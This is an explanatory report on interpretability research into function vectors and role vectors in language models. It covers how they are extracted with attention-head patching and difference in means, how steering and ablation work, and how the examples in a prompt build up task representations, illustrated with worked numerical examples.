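# Function Vectors and Role Vectors: Directions in a Language Model's Activations That Encode Tasks and Personas

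## What are function vectors and role vectors?

A function vector is a list of numbers taken from inside a language model while it works through examples of a task. When a researcher adds the vector to the model's internal state as it processes an unrelated prompt, the model performs that task. A role vector is a similar list that captures how the model's internal state shifts when it takes on a character or profession, such as a poet or a lawyer. Both come from research that treats tasks, traits and characters as directions in the space of a model's internal states.

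Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) coined the term "function vector" in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, continues the prompt "The word 'daily' means" with "every day". With a function vector for English-to-French translation added, it continues with "tous les jours", although the prompt doesn't mention French.

### Inside the model

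The models discussed here are autoregressive transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token from the ones before it. The model turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given token, a head forms a weighted mix of information from that token and the earlier ones. The MLP computes a new vector from the one at each position, without using the other positions.

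Neither component overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Todd and colleagues write the update at layer l as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

where hₗ is the residual stream after the layer, mₗ is the output of the MLP and aₗⱼ is the output of attention head number j. Take a residual stream with only two coordinates. If (1, 0) enters the layer, the MLP adds (0.5, 1) and two heads add (0, 2) and (−0.5, 0), then (1, 3) leaves it. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads in each. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

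A head computes its output in a smaller space, and a matrix of learned weights then projects the result up to the full width of the residual stream. Because every head's contribution ends up in the same space, Todd and colleagues can average a head's output over many prompts and add together the outputs of heads from nearby layers. The additive structure also makes intervention easy, because a researcher can add their own vector at some layer and the later layers receive the total.

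Researchers call any internal state of this kind an activation, and one run through all the layers a forward pass. A forward pass predicts one token. To write a whole answer, the model picks a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again, hundreds of times if necessary. Giving the antonym of a word may take a single forward pass, so research on function vectors mostly concerns one position, the last token of the prompt. A role hardly shows in one token. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) told the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play various occupations in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, and its answers averaged 227 tokens in one setting. Research on roles therefore averages over many positions and usually intervenes at many positions too.

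### Reading and writing a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is that a neural network encodes many features a person could name, such as sentiment or truthfulness, approximately as directions in its activation space. If so, a feature is more strongly present the further an activation lies along its direction, and moving the activation along that direction changes the feature's strength.

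*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, which covers some features, from a strong version, which covers all or nearly all of them and adds that the directions for different features are perpendicular, so that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. The perpendicularity condition is hard to satisfy. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the counterexample of a model that represents three concepts in two dimensions. Three directions cannot all be perpendicular to each other in two dimensions, so the model cannot adjust one concept without disturbing another. Function and role vectors need only the weak version, but they still have this overlap problem, because a direction built from a limited set of examples may also encode other features that happened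 to vary along with the intended one.

Researchers usually find a direction by taking the difference in means, which is the average activation over one set of inputs minus the average over another.

r = mean(A) − mean(B)

Suppose two answers given in a role produce the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two answers given without it produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the unit vector d = (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as r.

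Subtraction is needed because the raw averages point in nearly the same direction. The invented averages (5, 6) and (2, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 a right angle. In real activations, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 between those under a role prompt and those under the default prompt. The difference between them was only about a tenth as long as a typical token's activation.

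The projection d·x measures how far a new activation x lies along the direction d. It is computed by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. For x = (2, 1) this gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The mean without the role projects to 2.8 and the mean in the role to 7.8, so along d this x is close to the mean without the role. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the length of x, here 2/√5, or about 0.89. It ignores length, so it is useful for comparing role vectors. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared role vectors by cosine similarity and tracked a model's drift away from its default assistant character by projecting its activations at each turn onto a single direction.

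Writing means changing the activation while the model runs. Activation addition, also called steering, pushes x along the direction by a chosen amount a:

x′ = x + a·d

With a = 5, the activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). Its projection rises from 2 to 7, close to the role's average. Directional ablation instead removes whatever component the activation has along d:

x′ = x − d(d·x)

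Here that gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0.

Ablation sets the activation's projection onto d to zero, which does not return it to the default state. In the example, the roleless answers project to 2.8 on average, and neither set of answers has a projection of zero. Addition and ablation also often differ in where they are applied. In *Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) add the vector at one layer but ablate it at every layer, in both cases at all token positions. The strength of the addition varies too. They add the raw difference r once, which in the example moves the activation by 5 along d, while Sampedro Mazon and colleagues rescale the vector to a chosen fraction of the typical activation size at that layer.

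### What goes into each vector

Function vectors start from in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. A prompt might list several words with their antonyms and end with a new word. Todd and colleagues run many such prompts for one task and record the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token. They average each head's output over the prompts and add the averages together:

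v = Σ ā, summed over the selected heads

If one head outputs (1, 0) and (3, 2) on two prompts, its average output is (2, 1). If a second head outputs (0, 1) and (0, 3), its average is (0, 2). The function vector is the sum of these averages, (2, 3).

Computing a function vector involves no subtraction, which often causes confusion because most other steering vectors are differences. The procedure does use corrupted prompts, in which the researchers shuffle the example answers so that they no longer fit the task, but only to find the heads with a large causal effect. Activations from these prompts never enter the vector. The vector therefore keeps anything the selected heads write on every prompt, whatever the task.

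A role vector usually comes from a contrast. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues have the model answer each question twice, once under a system prompt that assigns an occupation and once under a default prompt that assigns none. They subtract the default activation from the occupation activation for each question, then combine the differences across questions. Lu and colleagues average a role's activations first, then compare the average with the default assistant or with other roles. Potertì and colleagues use no role prompt and instead compare questions that a chemist, for instance, might ask with generic ones.

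| | Function vector | Role vector |
|---|---|---|
| What goes into the average | Outputs of a few selected attention heads | The whole residual stream at a given layer |
| Over which tokens | The last token of each prompt | Usually all tokens of the answer |
| Compared with what | Nothing | Usually the default prompt or other roles |
| Inserted where | One layer, at the last token of the prompt; also at each new token when the model writes longer text | One layer or a few neighbouring ones, at the generated tokens or at every position |

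The tokens listed in the role column don't apply to Potertì and colleagues, who average activations at the positions just after the user's instruction, before the model has written anything.

"Task vector" has two senses. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) use it for something similar to a function vector. They run a model on the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and copy the entire residual stream at the final arrow, at an intermediate layer. This replaces the state at the arrow in a second prompt that contains only "Corn →". The intended answer is "Yellow". Plum is a dummy query, used so that the copied state cannot depend on corn. A task vector in this sense is a whole hidden state that replaces another, whereas a function vector is a sum of the outputs of a few attention heads and is added to the existing state.

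In the older sense, from Ilharco and colleagues (2023), a task vector is a direction in the model's weight space, such as the change in weights from training on a task. Adding one to the weights edits the model for every later input, while an activation vector affects only the runs in which someone inserts it. From here on, this report uses "task vector" in Hendel and colleagues' sense.

Persona vectors represent character traits, such as sycophancy, while role vectors represent characters and occupations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the difference in means between answers that show a trait and answers that do not. A persona vector therefore contrasts a trait with its absence or opposite, while a role vector often contrasts a role with the ordinary assistant. Usage is loose, however, and Lu and colleagues apply "persona vectors" to both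 roles and traits.

### Readable does not mean used

A direction that separates a lawyer's answers from default ones might track the role, or it could just as well track something that accompanies the role, such as longer sentences or legal vocabulary. Even a direction that does track the role may have no effect on the output, because a projection only measures activity along the direction and doesn't show whether any later component uses that part of the residual stream.

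A small experiment by Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, shows the gap between what can be decoded from a model's activations and what the model uses. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe, a simple model trained to predict some property from activations, predicted nesting depth from the residual stream with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Ablating the directions the probe had found did not reduce the model's accuracy on those versions. But blocking one attention link, from the closing bracket back to its partner, cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a randomly chosen link.

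The model may still use depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention computation, they found that the same directions help decide where attention goes. Whether ablation has an effect therefore depends on where it is done, and the models tested were very small. The gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses also appears in behaviour. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer from the final layer 73.9 per cent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate, on trials in which the model had just given a wrong one.

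A direction's name can also be misleading. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that directions named after correctness or safety often track the probability the model assigns to an answer. They trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one the model rated as more probable, and the probes still selected correct answers on new questions. In steering tests on Gemma-3-4B-PT, a vector built to favour correct answers favoured the wrong answer whenever the model had initially assigned it a higher probability. These experiments did not involve roles or function vectors, but the same doubt applies to any direction named after the data used to build it.

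Writing to a direction gives stronger evidence, because the researcher changes the model's state and then checks what the model does. However, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an intervention can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. If adding a lawyer vector produces lawyerly answers, the vector is enough to cause them under those conditions. Adding a random vector of the same size can rule out the possibility that any change that large would produce them. Neither test shows whether the model relies on the lawyer direction when given an ordinary prompt to act as a lawyer. Ablating the direction under that prompt tests this more directly.

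## How is a function vector extracted, and what does it do when inserted?

Todd and colleagues first ran GPT-J on prompts that each gave some words with their antonyms, followed by a new word. They averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12 across these prompts. They then added this average at the same layer while the model processed zero-shot prompts, which contained a word but no examples or request for an antonym. GPT-J answered with the antonym 24.3 per cent of the time.

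So the state at the last token seems to encode the task in a form that later layers can use, even in contexts where the task never appeared. But the hidden state also contains a lot of other information, such as the layout of the prompt. The rest of the method isolates the part that encodes the task.

### Finding the heads

Only attention heads can carry information about the task from the examples to the last token, so Todd and colleagues searched among the heads. GPT-J has 448 of them.

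Each of their prompts lists ten examples, with a word after "Q:" and its answer after "A:". An eleventh word follows with an empty "A:", so the model's next token should be the answer. For each task, they took 100 such prompts, kept only those on which the model ranked the right answer highest, and averaged each attention head's output at the last token across those prompts.

Every head has an average of this kind, whether or not it has anything to do with the task. To find the ones that matter, the researchers turned to the prompts with shuffled answers, in which "small" might follow "hot" and "cold" might follow "tall". A shuffled prompt keeps its layout and its stock of plausible answers, and loses only the rule that connects the two columns. They then ran the model on the shuffled prompt while replacing one head's output with that head's average from the intact prompts. Researchers call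 this kind of swap activation patching. The resulting rise in the probability of the right answer is the head's causal indirect effect:

CIE = P(right answer, shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt)

The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is the set of correct examples, the intermediate step is the head, and the outcome is the right answer. The effect is indirect because the correct examples influence the run only through that head's output.

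Here is the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a shuffled antonym prompt ends with "fast", and GPT-J gives "slow" a probability of 0.10. Replacing one head's output raises the probability to 0.16, an effect of 0.06. On a second shuffled antonym prompt, the same replacement raises the correct answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.22, an effect of 0.02. The head's average effect on antonyms is then (0.06 + 0.02)/2 = 0.04. If its average effect on country capitals is 0.02, its average over the two tasks is 0.03.

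For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues averaged over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. They left out tasks on which the model, given ten examples, did no better than always guessing the most common answer. This took about 200,000 patched runs, one for each head and prompt. Most heads had almost no effect, and the strongest had an average effect of only about 0.053. In Meta's Llama 2 70B, the strongest head reached about 0.037.

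The last step is to keep the heads with the largest average effects and add up their average outputs for the task. The researchers kept ten heads in GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks levelled off around there, though some tasks kept improving with more. In larger models they kept a similar share, two or three per cent of all heads: 20 in Llama 2 7B, 50 in Llama 2 13B and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B.

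The method uses the same heads for every task. GPT-J's antonym vector and its French vector are both sums of the outputs of the same ten heads, and they differ only because those outputs change with the examples. This suggests that the model has a common route for passing along whatever task the examples show, rather than a separate mechanism for each task. Later work studied how these heads build up their output from the examples.

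The selection also gives similar results when other researchers repeat it. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, reran the procedure on GPT-J for single tasks and recovered seven of the ten published heads for antonyms, eight for capitals and seven for past tenses. For antonyms, their top five matched exactly. Some mismatch is expected because the published ten come from an average over many tasks.

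Later papers vary this procedure. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) scores heads by their effect on zero-shot prompts instead of shuffled ones, and applies the method to the newer Qwen3-4B as well as GPT-J. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds the heads in the original way but sums their outputs on a single prompt, without averaging, to see what that prompt's examples contribute.

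### What insertion does

Todd and colleagues add the vector, without rescaling it, at the last token of a new prompt and at a layer about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 in Llama 2 70B). They count an answer as correct if the model's most probable next token is the first token of the expected answer. Their main results are averages over six tasks: giving a word's antonym, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, putting a verb in the past tense and making a noun plural.

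| Accuracy over six tasks | Zero-shot prompt | With function vector | Shuffled prompt | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The shuffled prompts start from a much higher baseline because they still contain information about the task. A list of countries paired with the wrong capitals shows that the answer should be a capital, and a model may guess the rest. The zero-shot prompt is a more demanding test because it has no examples, so the vector has to supply everything, including the kind of answer wanted.

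Adding the sum of ten heads' outputs works better than adding the average of the full hidden state to which those heads contribute. The difference is largest on zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples. Adding the average state, as in the initial test, raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy over the six tasks only from 5.5 to 9.5 per cent, although accuracy reached 79.5 per cent on shuffled prompts.

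These percentages cover only queries that the model already answered correctly when given ten examples. If a model gets 80 of 100 queries right with ten examples, the test uses those 80, and an accuracy of 57.5 per cent means 46 correct answers out of the original 100. The figure therefore measures how much of the model's in-context performance the vector reproduces, rather than how good the model is at the task. When the researchers ran GPT-J on all queries, accuracy fell slightly on a few tasks and otherwise stayed much the same, so the filter makes little difference to the conclusion.

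The six tasks may have suited the method. On 34 further tasks, average zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1 per cent in GPT-J and 74.2 per cent in Llama 2 70B. Some of these vectors did almost nothing in GPT-J, including those for synonyms, the sentiment of a film review, the sport an athlete plays and putting a word's first letter in lower case. Many of the extra tasks require the model to pick an item out of a list or a name out of a sentence. The researchers had chosen the heads using only tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, but the same heads also yielded working vectors for these extraction tasks.

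Todd and colleagues also tested the vector with 20 other prompt layouts, such as "input:" and "output:" in place of "Q:" and "A:". GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy was 40.0 per cent with the vector and 6.2 per cent without it. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points.

Ordinary sentences are a harder case because they contain nothing like a question followed by a blank. For these, the researchers added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at each token the model generated, then checked whether the right word appeared within five tokens, or ten for capitals. Without the vector, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym of x 0.3 per cent of the time. The antonym vector raised this to 67.7 per cent. Even when the prompt asked for a synonym, with "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the vector raised the rate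 of antonyms from 2.4 to 52.7 per cent.

Results for the other tasks depended heavily on the sentence. The past-tense vector gave the right form 67.2 per cent of the time after "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", and 16.1 per cent after "When I think of x, I usually". The vectors for plurals and French also did worst in the second sentence. That sentence doesn't put x in quotation marks or call it a word, so the model may be less likely to treat x as a word to transform, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

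The vectors also affect the text beyond a single word. With the French vector, GPT-J sometimes continues in French after translating the word. The capitals vector changes its recommendation to a visitor to Italy from Florence to Rome, which the model then calls the largest city in the world. Adding the vector at every generated token keeps steering the text towards capitals, and the model sometimes gets other facts wrong.

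### Why the layer matters

A function vector works best when inserted in the early and middle layers. Its effect drops sharply about two thirds of the way through the model (after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B) and is close to zero near the end. Todd and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector triggers a computation in later layers and does not itself contain the answer.

Adding the antonym vector works only when many layers are still to come, so those layers must process it further. A vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream until the end, where the model scores each possible next token by roughly how far the final state points in that token's direction. If the antonym vector worked by pushing the state straight towards the right word, adding it at layer 27 would work as well as adding it at layer 9.

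Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found vectors that act later in the model than function vectors do. In GPT2-Medium, a small older model, the state at the last token first comes to represent the country in the question, say Poland. An MLP at layer 19 of 24 then adds a vector that turns Poland into Warsaw. The same vector pushed the model towards Beijing when it was added to an unrelated prompt in which the state represented China. When the vector replaced the MLP outputs from layer 18 onwards, the right capital became the top prediction 21.3 per cent of the time. Such a vector works late because it performs the last step itself, on a word the state already represents, whereas a function vector leaves that step to the model.

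The late drop has another possible explanation. The residual stream usually grows longer from layer to layer, and since Todd and colleagues add the vector at the same size everywhere, it shifts a late state by a smaller proportion than an early one. They have a second argument, however, which doesn't depend on size. Suppose that some fixed vector v turned every word into its antonym by simple addition to the word's own vector. Then

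big + v = small and small + v = big

Substituting the first equation into the second gives big + 2v = big, so v must be zero, and "big" and "small" would have to be the same word. A single offset therefore cannot perform any task that, when repeated, eventually returns the original word.

A constant offset between words also can't represent "next day of the week", since seven steps forward return to the same day. Yet when GPT-J's "next item" vector is inserted, the model answers "Monday" to "Sunday", "January" to "December" and "a" to "z", whereas without the vector it repeats the word. The vector is the same for every query, so the part of the answer that depends on the query must come from the model's own processing. This rules out the simplest account of function vectors, that they are offsets between words, but it doesn't show what the later layers do.

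### What the vector contains

A function vector has as many coordinates as the residual stream, so researchers can feed it to the model's final step as if it were the last hidden state and see which tokens are most probable, a technique called the logit lens. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues found that the vector for capitals decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The past-tense vector decodes to verbs such as "received" and "changed", and the plural vector to nouns such as "cards" and "helmets". The antonym vector decodes to words about reversal or opposition, including "counterpart", "negate" and "destroy", but the vector for English-to-French translation decodes to nonsense.

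So for many tasks, the vector contains a list of typical answers. It may only make those words more likely, with the model producing the right one because the query already makes it more likely than the others. To test this, the researchers used optimisation to build substitute vectors that decoded to nearly the same probabilities as the original over its 100 most probable tokens. If the list were enough, the substitutes should have worked about as well as the original.

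Most of the substitute vectors failed. Zero-shot accuracy on antonyms was 48.2 per cent with the original vector and 4.8 per cent with the substitute. It fell from 70.5 to 5.7 per cent on capitalising, and from 44.7 to 4.8 per cent on French. The substitute did better on naming capitals, a task where a list of capitals helps, reaching 58.1 per cent against 83.2 for the original.

Substitutes that matched all 50,000 or so tokens recovered more, with 39.6 per cent on antonyms and 42.0 per cent on French. This supports the word-list account less than it seems to, because GPT-J's residual stream has only 4,096 coordinates. Matching the original vector on some 50,000 token probabilities therefore nearly copies it, whatever the tokens mean, except for its length, which the model's final step normalises away. The French result fits this reading, since the French vector's top tokens are nonsense,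 yet a substitute that matches all the tokens translates almost as well as the original. Length does matter when the vector is inserted, which may be why some full matches still fell well short, most of all for capitals, at 29.0 per cent.

The vector's effect on the model's predictions is more direct evidence. With the query "South Africa", the capitals vector raised the log probability of "Pret", the first piece of "Pretoria", by 4.7. It raised that of "London", a word the vector itself decodes to, by 1.3. If the logarithms are natural, "Pret" became about 110 times as likely and "London" less than four times as likely. With the query "Syria", "Damascus" rose most. The words that gain most are plausible answers to the particular query, and most of them are not among the vector's own top tokens.

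The same measurements show that accuracy can understate the effect. When asked for the French word for "wolf", GPT-J gave a wrong answer even with the vector, but the vector boosted "lou", the first token of "loup", more than any other token.

Whether function vectors decode to sensible words seems to depend on the model and on how the vector is built. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested six newer models of seven to nine billion parameters and found that vectors which produced the right answer over 90 per cent of the time still decoded to incoherent tokens. Its vectors were differences in mean activations between prompts with and without examples, not sums of head outputs, so the finding doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. But it strengthens the conclusion that a vector can work without decoding to any answers.

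### Adding and subtracting function vectors

If a function vector represents a task and not a set of words, it might be possible to build new tasks out of old ones. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first item (Italy), copy the last (France), or name the capital of the first (Rome). They extracted a vector for each of these three tasks from ordinary example prompts and combined them into a vector for a fourth, naming the capital of the last item (Paris):

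Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy

The sum makes sense if each vector splits into a part for which item to take and a part for what to do with it. Then the right-hand side is (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy). The "first" and "copy" parts cancel, leaving last + capital.

They did the same for seven other operations and compared the model's accuracy in three settings: with ten examples of the full task, zero-shot with a function vector extracted from such examples, and zero-shot with the composed sum. These tests used all queries, without filtering by whether the model could already answer them.

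| Task on the last item | GPT-J, ten examples | GPT-J, extracted vector | GPT-J, composed sum | Llama 2 70B, ten examples | Llama 2 70B, composed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Capitalise first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Product's company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
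| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

With a vector composed from the vectors for three simpler tasks, GPT-J got 60 per cent of the capitals right, nearly twice as many as with ten worked examples of the combined task. GPT-J evidently can find the last country and name its capital, but ten examples often fail to get it to do both, so here the composed vector specifies the task better than the examples do.

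The sum fails most clearly on French, where GPT-J's accuracy was 0.45 with ten examples and 0.06 with the sum. Even the vector extracted directly from examples of the full task reached only 0.16, so part of the failure arises before any vectors are added or subtracted. The past tense and the plural show the same pattern in GPT-J, where the sum does poorly and the extracted vector does little or no better. In Llama 2 70B, the extracted vector and the sum both work for the past tense, but both fail again for French.

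The successes also don't carry over reliably from one model to the next. In Llama 2 13B, which lies between the other two in size, the composed vector for capitals reached 0.37, against 0.73 for the extracted vector and 0.86 for ten examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that when composition works, it is because the model uses separate mechanisms to choose a word from the prompt and to transform it. They only tried combining a choice with a transformation, so the results don't show whether two transformations, such as finding an antonym and translating, can be combined by adding their vectors.

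### Replacing the whole state

Hendel and colleagues arrived at a similar result at about the same time without selecting any attention heads. They conjectured that during in-context learning, the first L layers compress the examples into a state that represents the task, and the remaining layers apply that state to the query. To test this, they had to separate the two stages, because in an ordinary run the early layers can also process the query and the later layers can still attend to the examples.

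The dummy query keeps the real query out of the first stage. The researchers also tried blocking attention to the query, but this performed poorly. In the second stage the prompt contains no examples, so the saved state is the model's only source of information about the task. They choose the layer L by testing candidate layers on a separate set of queries, and the best layer is at a similar intermediate depth in all the models.

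The test covered 18 simple tasks with one-token answers and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the replaced state, the models kept 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With neither the replaced state nor examples, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent. Results also varied by task. In GPT-J, replacing the state raised accuracy on turning a letter into upper case from zero to 0.94, close to the 1.00 reached with examples. Accuracy on turning a letter into lower case reached only 0.46, compared with 1.00 with examples. For the next letter of the alphabet, the replaced state did better than examples, at 1.00 against 0.86.

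Suppose a state has only two coordinates, and the state at the last token of the new prompt is (1, 3). Replacing it with a saved state of (4, 2) discards whatever the model had computed about the new prompt at that position. Replacement still works because the query word is at an earlier position, where later layers can read it. If the function vector for the task is (2, 3), adding it to the original state gives (3, 6), which still contains the original state.

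This also limits what each experiment can show. Replacement shows that the full state at one position is enough to specify the task, but not which part of that state encodes it. Summing a few heads' outputs narrows the search to about two per cent of the heads, and because addition leaves the existing state in place, it works in the middle of an ordinary sentence. The contrast may help explain why the average of the whole state did so badly in GPT-J when Todd and colleagues added it to zero-shot prompts, though neither paper tests this. A saved state that replaces another is one the model itself produced, whereas adding one full state to another roughly doubles whatever the two have in common and gives the later layers a kind of input they rarely receive.

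Where the two methods overlap, they give similar results. On the capitals task in GPT-J, replacing the state gave the right answer 72 per cent of the time, which is 90 per cent of the accuracy that Hendel and colleagues measured with examples in the prompt (80 per cent). Inserting the function vector gave the right answer on 83.2 per cent of the queries that the model could answer with examples. The layouts and word lists differ, so the similarity between these two figures is only weak evidence that the methods agree. The decoded words are also similar. In GPT-J, the task vector for capitals decodes to names such as "London" and "Paris", while the vector for translation from French decodes to nothing recognisable. In the larger LLaMA 13B, the translation vector's top 20 tokens include "English" and "translate", which describe the task but had not appeared in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads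 Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats the two papers as concurrent discoveries of the same thing.

Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector and the examples conflict, by leaving examples of one task in the prompt and inserting the task vector from another. The model mostly followed the vector, even though the examples were still available to the later layers. When the examples asked for the last item of a list and the vector was for the first item, the model gave the first item 78 per cent of the time. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time.

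This supports the view that, for simple tasks like these, later layers rely more on a summary at the last token than on the examples directly. Neither 2023 paper explains how the model forms that summary from the examples, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still called the mechanism poorly understood.

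## How do the examples in a prompt produce a function vector?

The output of function-vector heads at the last token depends on the examples earlier in the prompt. Since 2023, researchers have studied how these heads differ from simpler copying heads, how much each example contributes to the vector, and which tasks a single vector can't represent.

### Copying heads and function-vector heads

Before function vectors, the main explanation of in-context learning was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again later, an induction head at the second "Marie" attends to the token that followed the first one and makes "Curie" more probable. Copying like this can't produce a new antonym. In the prompt "big → small, hot → cold, fast →", an induction head at the last arrow would attend to the words after the earlier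 arrows and make "small" and "cold" more probable, but the correct answer is "slow".

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score induction, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. They measured how much attention each head gave, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came after its match in the first copy. For the function-vector score, they used each head's causal effect from the original extraction method, averaged over many tasks. They kept the top two per cent of heads on each score.

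In seven of the twelve models, the top function-vector heads and the top induction heads had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. The two scores are still related, because in most models the top function-vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the top induction heads rank about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the strongest induction heads can therefore also remove heads that carry task information.

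To measure each group's effect, Yin and Steinhardt removed the selected heads by replacing their outputs with their averages across all tasks. They then tested the models on 19 tasks they had not used for scoring, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but in models above one billion parameters, this extra loss largely disappeared when they left the top function-vector heads in place. When they removed function-vector heads and kept the top induction heads, accuracy still fell substantially. The two groups had similar effects only in the smallest model.

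The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them for their effect on answers to few-example prompts and then test them on the same kind of prompt. They select induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues (2022), who had argued for the importance of induction heads, measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as model size increased. So part of the disagreement is about what counts as in-context learning.

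Yin and Steinhardt also examined copies of seven Pythia models saved at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and their function-vector scores kept rising until the end of training. Many of these heads started with induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads, but their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

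Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that some heads learn first and later replace with a better one. Alternatively, these heads may perform induction and also help produce the function vector, and their induction scores may fall only because they attend to more things. This alternative has trouble explaining why accuracy drops when researchers remove only function-vector heads with low induction scores. The stepping-stone hypothesis doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Removing induction heads during training would test these explanations more directly, but Yin and Steinhardt leave that to future work.

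### What each example adds

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Entang Wang and colleagues took apart the function vectors of individual prompts, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They blocked the last token's attention to everything except one example and the new word, and recorded the resulting function vector. Repeating this for each example gave a set of partial vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. They then looked for weights that would rebuild the full vector:

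v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights could depend on an example's position but had to be the same for every prompt in a batch. The rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones, and the fit explained at least 87.5 per cent of the variance. The rebuilt vectors also recovered most of the real vectors' effect on accuracy when inserted into prompts without examples.

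This additivity comes partly from how attention works, because a head's output is a weighted sum of contributions from each position. But the weights must also be fairly similar from prompt to prompt, or a single set of weights would have fitted badly.

Earlier examples also affect later ones, because in the lower layers the tokens of each example can attend to the examples before it. The model may therefore interpret the fifth example in light of the first four. Entang Wang and colleagues compared the intact model with one in which they blocked attention between examples but still let the last token attend to all of them. On ordinary prompts, function-vector heads in the blocked version mostly gave more attention to the later examples. In the intact model, they spread their attention more evenly when the prompt had many examples.

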